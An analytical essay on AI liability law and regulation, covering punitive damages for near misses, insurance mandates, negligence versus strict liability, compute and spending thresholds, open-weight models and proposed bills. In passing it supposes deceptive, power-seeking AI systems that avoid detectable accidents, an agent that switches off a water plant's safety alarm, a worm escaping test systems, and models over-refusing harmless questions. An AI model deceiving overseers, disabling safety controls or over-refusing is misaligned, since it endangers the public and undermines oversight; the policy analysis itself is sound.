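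The drug trial example has the same flaw. Weil supposes a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, and divides it among 100 patients at $20 million each. That amount is right only if an accident was certain. If the chance of an accident was 20%, the awards should total $10 billion.

Elsewhere Weil reasons as if dividing by *q*. *Your AI Breaks It?* estimates that if 1,000 warning shots occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but that ten warning shots per catastrophe would probably be too few. This follows from *rH*/*q*, under which the catastrophe can be *q*/*r* times as large as the award. In the example above, *q*/*r* is 1,000 and the award is $10 billion, already as large as the biggest insurance policies.

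The method cannot handle extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion before dividing by *q*.

### Insurance that grows with the danger

The threat of damages will not deter a developer that thinks AI is safe. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory, and require more cover for models with more potentially dangerous abilities. Regulators would assess these abilities from forecasts before training and tests before deployment, and set the amount of cover by estimating the worst harm the system could do. Insurers and investors would then make the final decision, since a developer could go ahead only if it could get an affordable policy or its investors put up enough capital to cover the risk themselves.

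Requiring developers to carry liability insurance brings in an insurer that loses money if it underestimates the risk, and it makes the developer pay for its risk from the day of release. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. For the most dangerous models, the requirement would work much like a licence granted by an underwriter, so, as with a licence, somebody must be able to stop a developer that doesn't have one. It also depends on whether insurers can price the risk.

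### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

The award is proportional to *r*, and experts disagree enormously about *r*. If a jury in the example accepted an *r* of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would rise from $10 billion to $1 trillion. At 1 in 10 million, it would fall to $100 million. Jurors would choose the figure after hearing rival experts, though judges would decide whether punitive damages are available and could overturn an absurd result.

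Weil suggests breaking the risk into specific routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate whether the model could take it, and another whether the model would do so if it could. Adding up the risks from each route would give a minimum estimate, since there may be routes that nobody tested. Jurors would also have to ignore hindsight and estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at release.

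Weil's main reply is that every safety policy depends on a guess about the size of the risk, and that regulators have to guess earlier, before any system has failed. This is a good answer to people who would rather trust an agency. But an agency can require a precaution once it is confident that the danger outweighs the cost, whereas a jury has to decide on a specific amount of damages.

Weil also argues that erratic jury awards do no harm if they are unbiased, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. This holds only if the company can pay even the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and juries award nothing nine times in ten and $100 billion the tenth time. The average is correct, but a company worth $50 billion would pay only $5 billion on average. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that raises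 damages for each item a system meets on a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary and doubts that jurors would agree on borderline cases, such as whether a system had partly improved itself.

### Fewer accidents, same danger

A company might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large danger. For example, it could train a model out of the kinds of misbehaviour that lead to lawsuits without making it less willing to seize power. Weil takes this worry seriously, and dividing by *q* partly addresses it. If the company halves the chance of an accident to 0.5%, the award doubles to $20 billion, so the company still expects to pay $100 million. It can lower that amount only by reducing *r*. If courts awarded *rH* without dividing, halving the chance of an accident would halve the expected payment, and the company would profit from hiding the warning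 signs.

This answer stops working when accidents become very rare. At *q* = 0.1% the award should be $100 billion, twice what the company is worth, and at zero no one has grounds to sue. A patient, deceptive system would produce few or no such accidents. Weil hopes that short-sighted systems and failed attempts to seize control would still cause enough near misses, and notes that the threat of damages works as long as companies expect such cases. But Weil concedes that if near misses look unlikely, governments may need a backstop such as requiring approval before release, as they do for drugs.

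### What American law allows

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful company would owe none, even if it were strictly liable. Courts are also reluctant, on constitutional grounds, to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of ordinary damages, and the patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times their ordinary damages. There is no precedent for punishing a company for harm that never happened, and judges could not easily drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone.

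Weil does not expect courts to try this. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky, both economists, argued decades ago for using punitive damages to correct weak deterrence, but courts did not adopt the idea. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement by statute. The constitutional limit would remain, but a statute would give companies fair warning, which is one of the Supreme Court's concerns.

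Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks that even a lawful award would be too vague a signal, and that companies might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Trout proposes that every developer training above a compute threshold pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, before anything goes wrong. To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and encourage honesty by rewarding answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. Part of the revenue would fund safety research.

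Unlike Weil's award, the fee would apply even to a developer whose models never have a small accident. It would not apply to anyone who modifies a downloaded model without a large training run.

Another proposal, published on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2025, would make frontier AI companies share financial responsibility for each other's catastrophes, so each would benefit from giving the others its safety techniques. This would raise the amount available to victims, but even together the companies could not pay for the largest disasters.

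### What strict liability costs

Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar, questions whether strict liability would benefit potential victims at all. According to the abstract of his *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, most scholars favour strict liability because victims will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. But many victims already have health insurance that covers their injuries. If the AI company must also insure against those injuries, the public pays for two policies that cover the same loss, partly through higher prices. Strict liability could make AI safer and still leave people worse off if the extra insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth.

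The argument is strongest for frequent, ordinary injuries. It applies much less to catastrophes, which neither side's insurance would be enough to cover. But Weil's scheme relies on near misses among ordinary cases, so a legislature persuaded by Geistfeld might reserve strict liability for accidents that resemble a catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence, with changes, is the better general rule. If a model taught coding so well that a novice learned to break into a crypto wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Developers would tend to respond by making their models less useful to everyone, because they would pay for all the harm from misuse but receive only part of the benefit of honest use. For example, their models would refuse too often when asked about safe doses of a common medicine.

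Weil would reward public benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that even a heavily subsidised company would gain by blocking each risky answer, unless the subsidy depended on the answer. Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact such a precise scheme, and that running it would take great skill.

Confining strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would avoid most of this, but courts would have to decide which abilities qualify. An ability to attack a power grid unaided surely does. The answer is less clear for an ability to find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks any sensible answer would weigh risks against benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases. Once many powerful models are in circulation, releasing another that can hack might help defenders more than attackers, and under strict liability courts would not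 consider that benefit.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine to help victims prove their cases. If a chatbot urged a teenager towards suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from that fact alone, without expert evidence about the developer's methods. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The doctrine answers much of Weil's complaint about proof when a model plainly goes wrong. It helps less when a criminal misuses a model that works as designed, and it does not settle whether the company should have released the model at all.

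Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury may find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, in which case it owes nothing and survives.

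The size of this advantage depends on the numbers. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth $5 billion risks causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among several levels of precaution. The two right-hand columns below show the cost of the precautions plus the expected loss.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining risk | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
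|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive precautions, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic ones. Negligence does better than strict liability if courts treat the advanced precautions as reasonable care, because the company can then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts demand the comprehensive precautions, the company chooses the basic ones and accepts the risk of ruin, because that costs it $60 million instead of $200 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive precautions, but on these figures the incentive is too weak to make the company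 adopt them.

Weil's punitive damages can lead the company to take comprehensive precautions if near misses are common. Suppose the company also has a 10% chance of a compensable accident, whatever precautions it takes, and a court then awards *rH*/*q*. With basic precautions, the award would exceed what the company is worth, and its total expected cost would be $560 million. With comprehensive precautions, the award would be $2 billion and the total expected cost $405 million, so the company would choose those. If the chance of an accident were only 1%, the award would bankrupt the company at every level of precaution, and it would again choose basic precautions.

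Ramakrishnan thinks no liability rule is enough. The threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, because what they find can become evidence against them. Yet society relies on developers to discover these dangers, and experts would need the developers' test results to estimate *r* for a jury. Ramakrishnan writes that liability after the fact is, on its own, "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that governments urgently need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs.

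## The case that rules on developers are still needed

Ramakrishnan wants the government to check developers before any harm occurs, but it can do so only if it can find them. Often it can't find them once an ability has spread. New abilities are easier to police because the first company to reach one still has to spend an enormous amount of money. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that put the big American technology companies' AI spending for the year at over $700 billion. Only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

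Toner opposes nonproliferation, or trying to keep a particular ability out of circulation indefinitely, but leaves room for rules on AI developers. Toner thinks security features built into chips, for example, would do little against terrorists but might one day help America and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. Toner's argument also does not cover AI takeover, because people have often adapted to criminals using new tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

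Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation privately worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse, and want only to delay the spread of new abilities by a year or two. She suspects they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. This muddles the debate, since a rule against takeover could start with a handful of companies, while a permanent rule against misuse would have to cover everyone who can run a copy of a model.

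### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists could let small groups of terrorists cause catastrophes that only states could cause before. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

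Their plan tries to block each way such a group could get hold of a dangerous model. Governments would track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium, to stop the group from training or running its own model. Developers would have to guard their models' weights against theft. They would also build in safeguards so that their services don't help with attacks, and the law would make their liability clearer. None of this helps if a developer publishes the weights, so Hendrycks and colleagues also say that no one should release the weights of a model with expert-level skill in virology.

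They do not expect these measures to keep out a superpower, and call security that strong implausible. Their paper addresses rivalry between great powers separately, proposing that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence. The plan against terrorists therefore depends on every state with such a model, including any that stole it, also keeping it from terrorists. States have a selfish reason to do this, because an engineered pathogen could easily spread back to them.

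The red line on virology is the easiest part to justify, since it covers a single ability against which defences are weak. But as training gets cheaper, more developers in more countries will be able to cross that line, and a single release would be enough to break it. GLM-5.3 is already an example of how quickly this can happen in cybersecurity. The plan seems more likely to delay the spread of such abilities by months or years than to prevent it permanently.

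### Lawsuits until a regulator exists

Regulating developers takes new laws, which may come slowly. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggest relying on lawsuits in the meantime, because American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the company's test systems and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable even though it had not released the model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models came close to this scenario.

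Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits even after a regulator is set up. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks one would risk damages as well as a fine. Companies also find it harder to lobby courts in fifty states than one agency, and a jury can consider a precaution that no official thought of. But if Van der Merwe and colleagues had to choose between lawsuits and regulation, they would probably choose regulation.

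Rules on developers are still needed partly because many victims will never find out whom to sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen may not learn that AI was involved. Lawsuits can also take years, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. The threat of damages has the least effect on a company that wrongly believes its model is safe, and that company will release its model while more realistic rivals hold back. A rule requiring every developer to take the same precaution would apply to that company whatever it believes about the risk.

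Ramakrishnan has since grown more doubtful about relying on lawsuits. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 thought that they were emerging. The later article adds that liability could increase the danger after a disaster, because a developer that caused it and expects the damages to ruin it has little left to lose and may race ahead even faster in the hope of earning enough to survive.

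Weil replied to van der Merwe and colleagues that regulators understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that no rules short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of ability could make arbitrarily capable systems safe. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test models, report the results and protect the weights, because a regulator can impose those duties without knowing how to make AI safe.

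Weil also accepts some need for direct regulation. Companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign intelligence agencies without government help. And if Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then cut corners to stay ahead, no court would hold Meta liable for OpenAI's accident.

### Why compute thresholds age badly

Laws that regulate developers have to specify which ones they cover, and most lawmakers have used training compute to do so. President Biden's executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, which no model on the market had reached at the time.

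*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists practical advantages of compute thresholds. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, there are accepted ways to measure it, and data centre operators can check the figure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a threshold that rises over time, because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

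SB 1047, the California bill that Howard opposed, used the same 10^26 figure and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers above the threshold would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

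SB 1047 was written on the assumption that better models would need bigger training runs. Much of o1's improvement came instead from a later stage of training and from inference, the computation a model does while answering. The same model does better when it uses more of this computation. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold counts only training compute. It also reports four ways a developer could build a leading model and stay below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more inference.

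Even training compute is becoming hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computation counts. They would also have to decide how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below the threshold.

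The same ability needs less compute every year. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts algorithmic efficiency gains at around 400% a year. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies spend more. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Yet the threshold may miss the models that matter most. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The list did not include Anthropic's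 Mythos, which had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Because the list relies on outside estimates, Mythos may have been above the threshold, but outsiders could not easily tell.

Legislators have tried to fix the thresholds. After DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models too, but the final version did not. California dropped a clause that would have had its attorney general warn legislators about dangerous developers with fewer resources. The EU kept more flexibility, since its AI Office can apply the strictest rules to a model below the threshold. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

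Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI define frontier models by their abilities and update the definition regularly, which would aim the rules directly at the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that abilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of the risks may first arise. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation.

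### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company itself, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what those companies would have to do. The requirements could range from disclosing safety tests and any dangerous abilities they find to licences and constant inspection, as with nuclear power plants.

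They compare AI developers with banks. Drug regulators approve individual drugs, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does elsewhere, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI companies also change their products constantly, and Ball notes some update their models almost weekly. If the law applies to the company, nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as new. The company could report at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious new risk.

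Supervising the company also covers dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might have a skilled AI agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. It might also use a model only internally, where rules on sales and releases would not apply.

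Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules can deal with such dangers. A company's customers are unlikely to spot a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training, and may be deceived themselves. Use-based rules can also burden far more businesses than rules on developers. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or medical care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that even advertising a job on social media might have required one, since the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

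Ball also argues that police cannot keep up with crimes that software commits in bulk. If AI agents carried out 10,000 successful frauds in a day, police under a purely use-based system would have to investigate each one, while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. This argument assumes that the developer can still intervene, but Ball acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often cannot.

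Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about the role of lawsuits alongside such rules. Ball would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises. Ball points out that telephone companies do not pay for frauds that people commit by phone. Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, warn that such protection would give companies less reason to do more than the rules require, which is a serious drawback when safety practices are still so undeveloped.

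### When a cheaper developer catches up

A spending threshold works well against the problem that o1-mini posed, because a large company would remain covered however little it spent on training a particular model. The threshold works much less well against a smaller company that copies the leader.

Ball expects any ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months. If a company spends $2 billion on reaching a new ability, a follower could reach it a year later for about $200 million, well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Distillation could cut the cost further. The law would cover the leader, which by then would have moved on to something more advanced, but not the follower, whose model might be the one that criminals download. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover this follower but not the next, which might need only $20 million. An American law would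 also have little power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights, however much the company spends.

Companies might also try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. This is a smaller problem, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. Such splitting would also be easy to notice because so few firms are near the frontier.

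California's current law, SB 53, combines both approaches. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan call mixed triggers a sensible intermediate step. But a revenue test, unlike a spending test, would leave out a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold much.

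A rule on the leading companies could still help protect people from the companies catching up to them. It could require the leaders to guard their weights and detect the fraudulent accounts that rivals use for distillation, which would slow those rivals down. It could also require the leaders to warn the government when they find a dangerous new ability. Anthropic chose to give defenders a head start with Mythos, but another company might have released such a model to everyone at once. The rule would also apply to any large American company that plans to publish a model's weights, while the company can still decide not to.

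Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate once highly dangerous abilities have spread widely, though they think it would still be necessary for the newest systems. For other systems, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier had a dangerous ability, a separate rule could cover them, but probably not for long. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They most firmly support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend.

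## Who can be sued once a model can be downloaded?

Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good rule for abilities that have already spread widely. Negligence law could help, because it applies to everyone and no regulator has to find the careless company in advance. But victims need a defendant they can identify, bring to court and make pay, and such a defendant is harder to find when anyone can download the model.

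Suppose a laboratory in China trains a model and publishes its weights. An American start-up downloads the model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialised data) to run computer networks, and licenses its version to an American software company, which builds an AI agent on it and sells subscriptions. One day a town's water treatment fails, and 600 people become seriously ill. In one version, a criminal bought a subscription and used the agent to break into the water utility. In the other, the utility was the customer, and the agent switched off a safety alarm that kept interrupting its work.

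### The defendants under ordinary American law

The victims' chances against each defendant look roughly like this.

| Defendant | Is there a claim? | Can they prove causation? | Does a court have power over it? | Can they collect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Yes | Yes, if caught | Usually, unless abroad | Almost nothing |
| Chinese laboratory | Perhaps, in negligence | With difficulty | Doubtful | Only from assets within reach |
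| Start-up | Yes, if it was careless | Probably | Yes | Very little |
| Software company | Yes, if it was careless | Probably, from its own logs | Yes | Something, especially if insured |

The criminal who misuses a model is the easiest party to blame, but suing them is the least useful option. Arnold told the US Senate in *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that victims go uncompensated if they can only sue small, hostile actors with little money.

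The laboratory may have much more money than the other possible defendants. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer's general duty of care covers publishing weights, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds. Product liability is less promising for plaintiffs because it applies only to commercial sale or distribution. A court might count a free release as commercial if the laboratory meant it to attract customers for its paid services, but almost certainly would not without such a motive.

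The law professor Bryan Choi thinks open-source developers deserve no special treatment. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, he traces the opposing view to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from paying for the harm they caused. But even without an exemption, the laboratory can point out that the start-up changed the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that any court would blame the developer for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to distrust the university.

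Next, the victims need a court with power over the laboratory. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped a worker from suing a British manufacturer in New Jersey, where its machine had injured his hand, because the manufacturer had not aimed its business at that state. A laboratory that posts a model for anyone to download has arguably done even less to target the victims' state. It would be easier to sue there if it also sold access to customers in that state.

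A judgment is also worth little if the laboratory's money is in China, where courts have enforced few American judgments. Plaintiffs do better against a company that wants to keep selling in America. Thousands of American homeowners sued over Chinese drywall that gave off corrosive gases. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, skipped a court hearing in 2014 and returned only after the judge had barred it from doing business in the United States. It settled in 2019 for about $248 million, a decade after the first lawsuits. A laboratory that only gives away weights would lose little from a ban on doing business, and people could keep downloading its model.

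The American firms are easier to sue. The start-up may have been careless if it sold its version without testing how fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour, but it probably could not pay a judgment. The software company chose the model, sold the agent and kept records of what the agent did. If it has to pay, its contract with the start-up may limit how much it can recover. In the alarm version, the victims could also sue the utility for failing to supervise the agent.

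In that version, each firm might argue that the agent acted on its own. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. But the law gives victims no new claim, so they still have to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness made them ill.

The victims in this example at least suffered a kind of harm that negligence law covers. If the agent had instead tricked 600 people into sending money to a fake charity, they might have no negligence claim, because the duty of care covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

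### Proving which model did it

The software company's logs make causation fairly easy to prove. Suppose instead that the criminal had avoided both American firms, downloaded the laboratory's model and run it on a home computer. Only the laboratory is left to sue, and there may be no record of which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a perverse reason to publish its weights, since use through the developer's own servers leaves records that victims can use in court. The incentive is stronger under strict liability, because under negligence the developer also has to worry that a jury will call publication careless.

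American courts sometimes make causation easier to prove, especially when the defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for over five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but an appeals court still ordered full damages. Similar leniency would help victims who know whose model the criminal used but cannot prove that more testing would have prevented the attack.

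Victims would find it harder to sue a developer if they did not know whose model had been used to harm them. The closest precedent concerns DES, a drug that doctors once gave to pregnant women and that harmed some of their daughters decades later. The daughters could seldom tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let them sue the manufacturers anyway and collect from each according to its share of the market. That worked because the companies had all sold the same drug and the court could use sales to divide the damages. The same approach would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because they differ in how dangerous they are, nobody tracks which ones criminals use, and many of the developers that owed a share would be abroad.

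Even if investigators find a laboratory's model on the criminal's computer, the laboratory can argue that the attack would have happened without its release, because many other downloadable models would have worked just as well. A court might reject this argument, since accepting it could let every developer escape liability by pointing to the others. But the argument gets stronger as more models gain the ability used in the attack, and it is weakest for the first developer to publish a model with that ability.

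### Crime as an intervening cause

Someone who carelessly creates a danger is not always liable when a criminal takes advantage of it, because courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as an intervening cause that breaks the legal link between the carelessness and the harm. Arnold warned the Senate that courts might treat a criminal's misuse or alteration of an AI model this way. American courts have often protected sellers of cars and guns from claims over what customers did with the products. They have also generally refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how people use the gun and not from the sale.

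Victims can reply that the developer should have foreseen the crime. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that kind of crime likely. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to anthrax, holding that anyone who keeps it must take care to prevent criminals from stealing it and killing people with it.

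Foreseeability should be easy to prove against a leading AI developer. Several have publicly promised to test their models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, so they can hardly claim that such misuse surprised them. They also know that users can remove a downloaded model's refusals. A plaintiff would have more trouble showing that publishing the model was unreasonable. A laboratory can secure its anthrax at little expense and continue its research, but a developer that withholds its weights also keeps them from honest researchers and defenders. A jury that weighed those benefits might find the release reasonable.

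### The ARCH Act and its compute threshold

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 model bill for state legislatures, would remove many of these difficulties in the worst cases. It would declare the development of frontier AI abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The 600 victims would qualify. They would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and developers could not avoid liability by blaming the model's autonomy.

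The Act would hold liable every frontier developer in the "chain of development" that produced the model. Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the whole sum from any one developer, which could then claim a share from the others. The Act would exempt companies that use, host or resell a model or build products on it, unless a frontier developer controls them. Exempt companies could still face negligence claims under existing law. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers now use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

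In the water example, the Act would exempt the software company and the utility. The start-up would not be liable under it either, because a frontier developer must have conducted a training run above 10^26 operations and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. The Chinese laboratory could be liable only if it has ever crossed that threshold, and Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models above 10^26 operations included no Chinese ones. If the laboratory has not crossed it, nobody in the example would owe the victims anything under the Act.

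A liability rule can therefore have the same weakness as a capability limit. The ARCH Act applies only after harm occurs, and it defines a frontier model by what the model can do. But whether anyone has to pay depends on a fixed compute threshold, which will go out of date as training becomes more efficient. The bill puts the threshold of 10^26 in brackets, so legislators could choose another number, but that would only postpone the problem.

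The ARCH Act's threshold is better designed than the one in SB 1047. The training run that brings a company under the Act need not be the run that produced the harmful model, so a company that has crossed the threshold once would also be liable for its small models, including one like o1-mini. The institute's summary describes a narrower rule, in which the harmful model itself must have exceeded the threshold, so legislators who rely on the summary could misunderstand the bill. Even the broader rule misses companies that follow at lower cost and have never crossed the threshold.

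The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) would have left a smaller gap than the ARCH Act. It recommended strict liability for the most advanced systems and included a lower level, absent from the ARCH Act, at which developers would be presumed negligent unless they proved they had been careful.

Even if the laboratory is above the threshold, victims still have to sue it and collect damages. The bill covers harm to a state's residents and models used within the state, but a state statute cannot give courts more power over foreign companies than the Constitution allows. The bill also does not require developers to buy insurance or post a bond from which victims could be paid.

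The joint liability could also fall on a company that had nothing to do with the release. The chain of development includes the developer of any base model used to derive the harmful one, and the bill counts distillation as a way of deriving a model. Suppose the Chinese laboratory had trained its model on answers taken without permission from an American company's model. A court could excuse the American company if its contribution was too remote. Otherwise the company could have to pay all 600 victims, because it would be the only member of the chain whose assets they could reach. This would give American companies a strong reason to prevent distillation, but it would be harsh on a company that had tried to.

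For open releases, the Act limits strict liability to catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable and that happen within five years. The five-year limit makes some sense because, on Kembery's estimate of falling costs, criminals will by then have many other ways to get the same ability. But the Act's general rule for frontier models has neither limit, so a developer could argue that it faces less liability if it publishes its weights than if it keeps them on its own servers. Victims would answer that the general rule covers open models too, in which case the clause on open releases adds almost nothing. Legislators should settle which reading applies before they copy the bill.

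### Making the nearest firm pay

The institute's other bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, avoids the compute problem by defining a frontier developer as anyone who has conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or controls a frontier model. The bill again defines a frontier model by what it can do, so the start-up would count as a developer however little compute it used for training. The software company would be jointly liable as a deployer, and a website that hosts the weights as part of its business might be too.

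Under this bill, victims would have to show that the model was defective, which the ARCH Act would not require. To help them do so, the bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and so caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, nor would any change that the developer should have known its release would enable, which probably includes removing the model's refusals.

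A drawback of the broad definition is that a hobbyist who posts a modified version of a powerful model might face the same kind of liability as OpenAI. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that hobbyists should pay for defects in models they merely pass on. But courts have sometimes made everyone in a supply chain liable, partly because the nearest seller may be the only one the victim can reach. If the developer is anonymous or foreign, the hobbyist could be in that position.

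The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply this reasoning to companies that use AI. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability. According to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake Andersson, a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, and could then try to recover the developer's share. A deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

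This rule best fits the alarm version of the example. The utility used the agent, so it could have to pay what the Chinese laboratory would have owed for a defect in the model. A company considering a free model without a solvent American developer for victims to sue would have to count that potential liability as part of the model's cost. Courts could apply the rule without estimating anyone's training compute, and it would put pressure on developers they cannot reach by influencing which models deployers choose. But the rule is hard on a small utility, which could not have found a hidden flaw in the weights. The bill also defines deployers broadly enough to include people who use AI for their own purposes.

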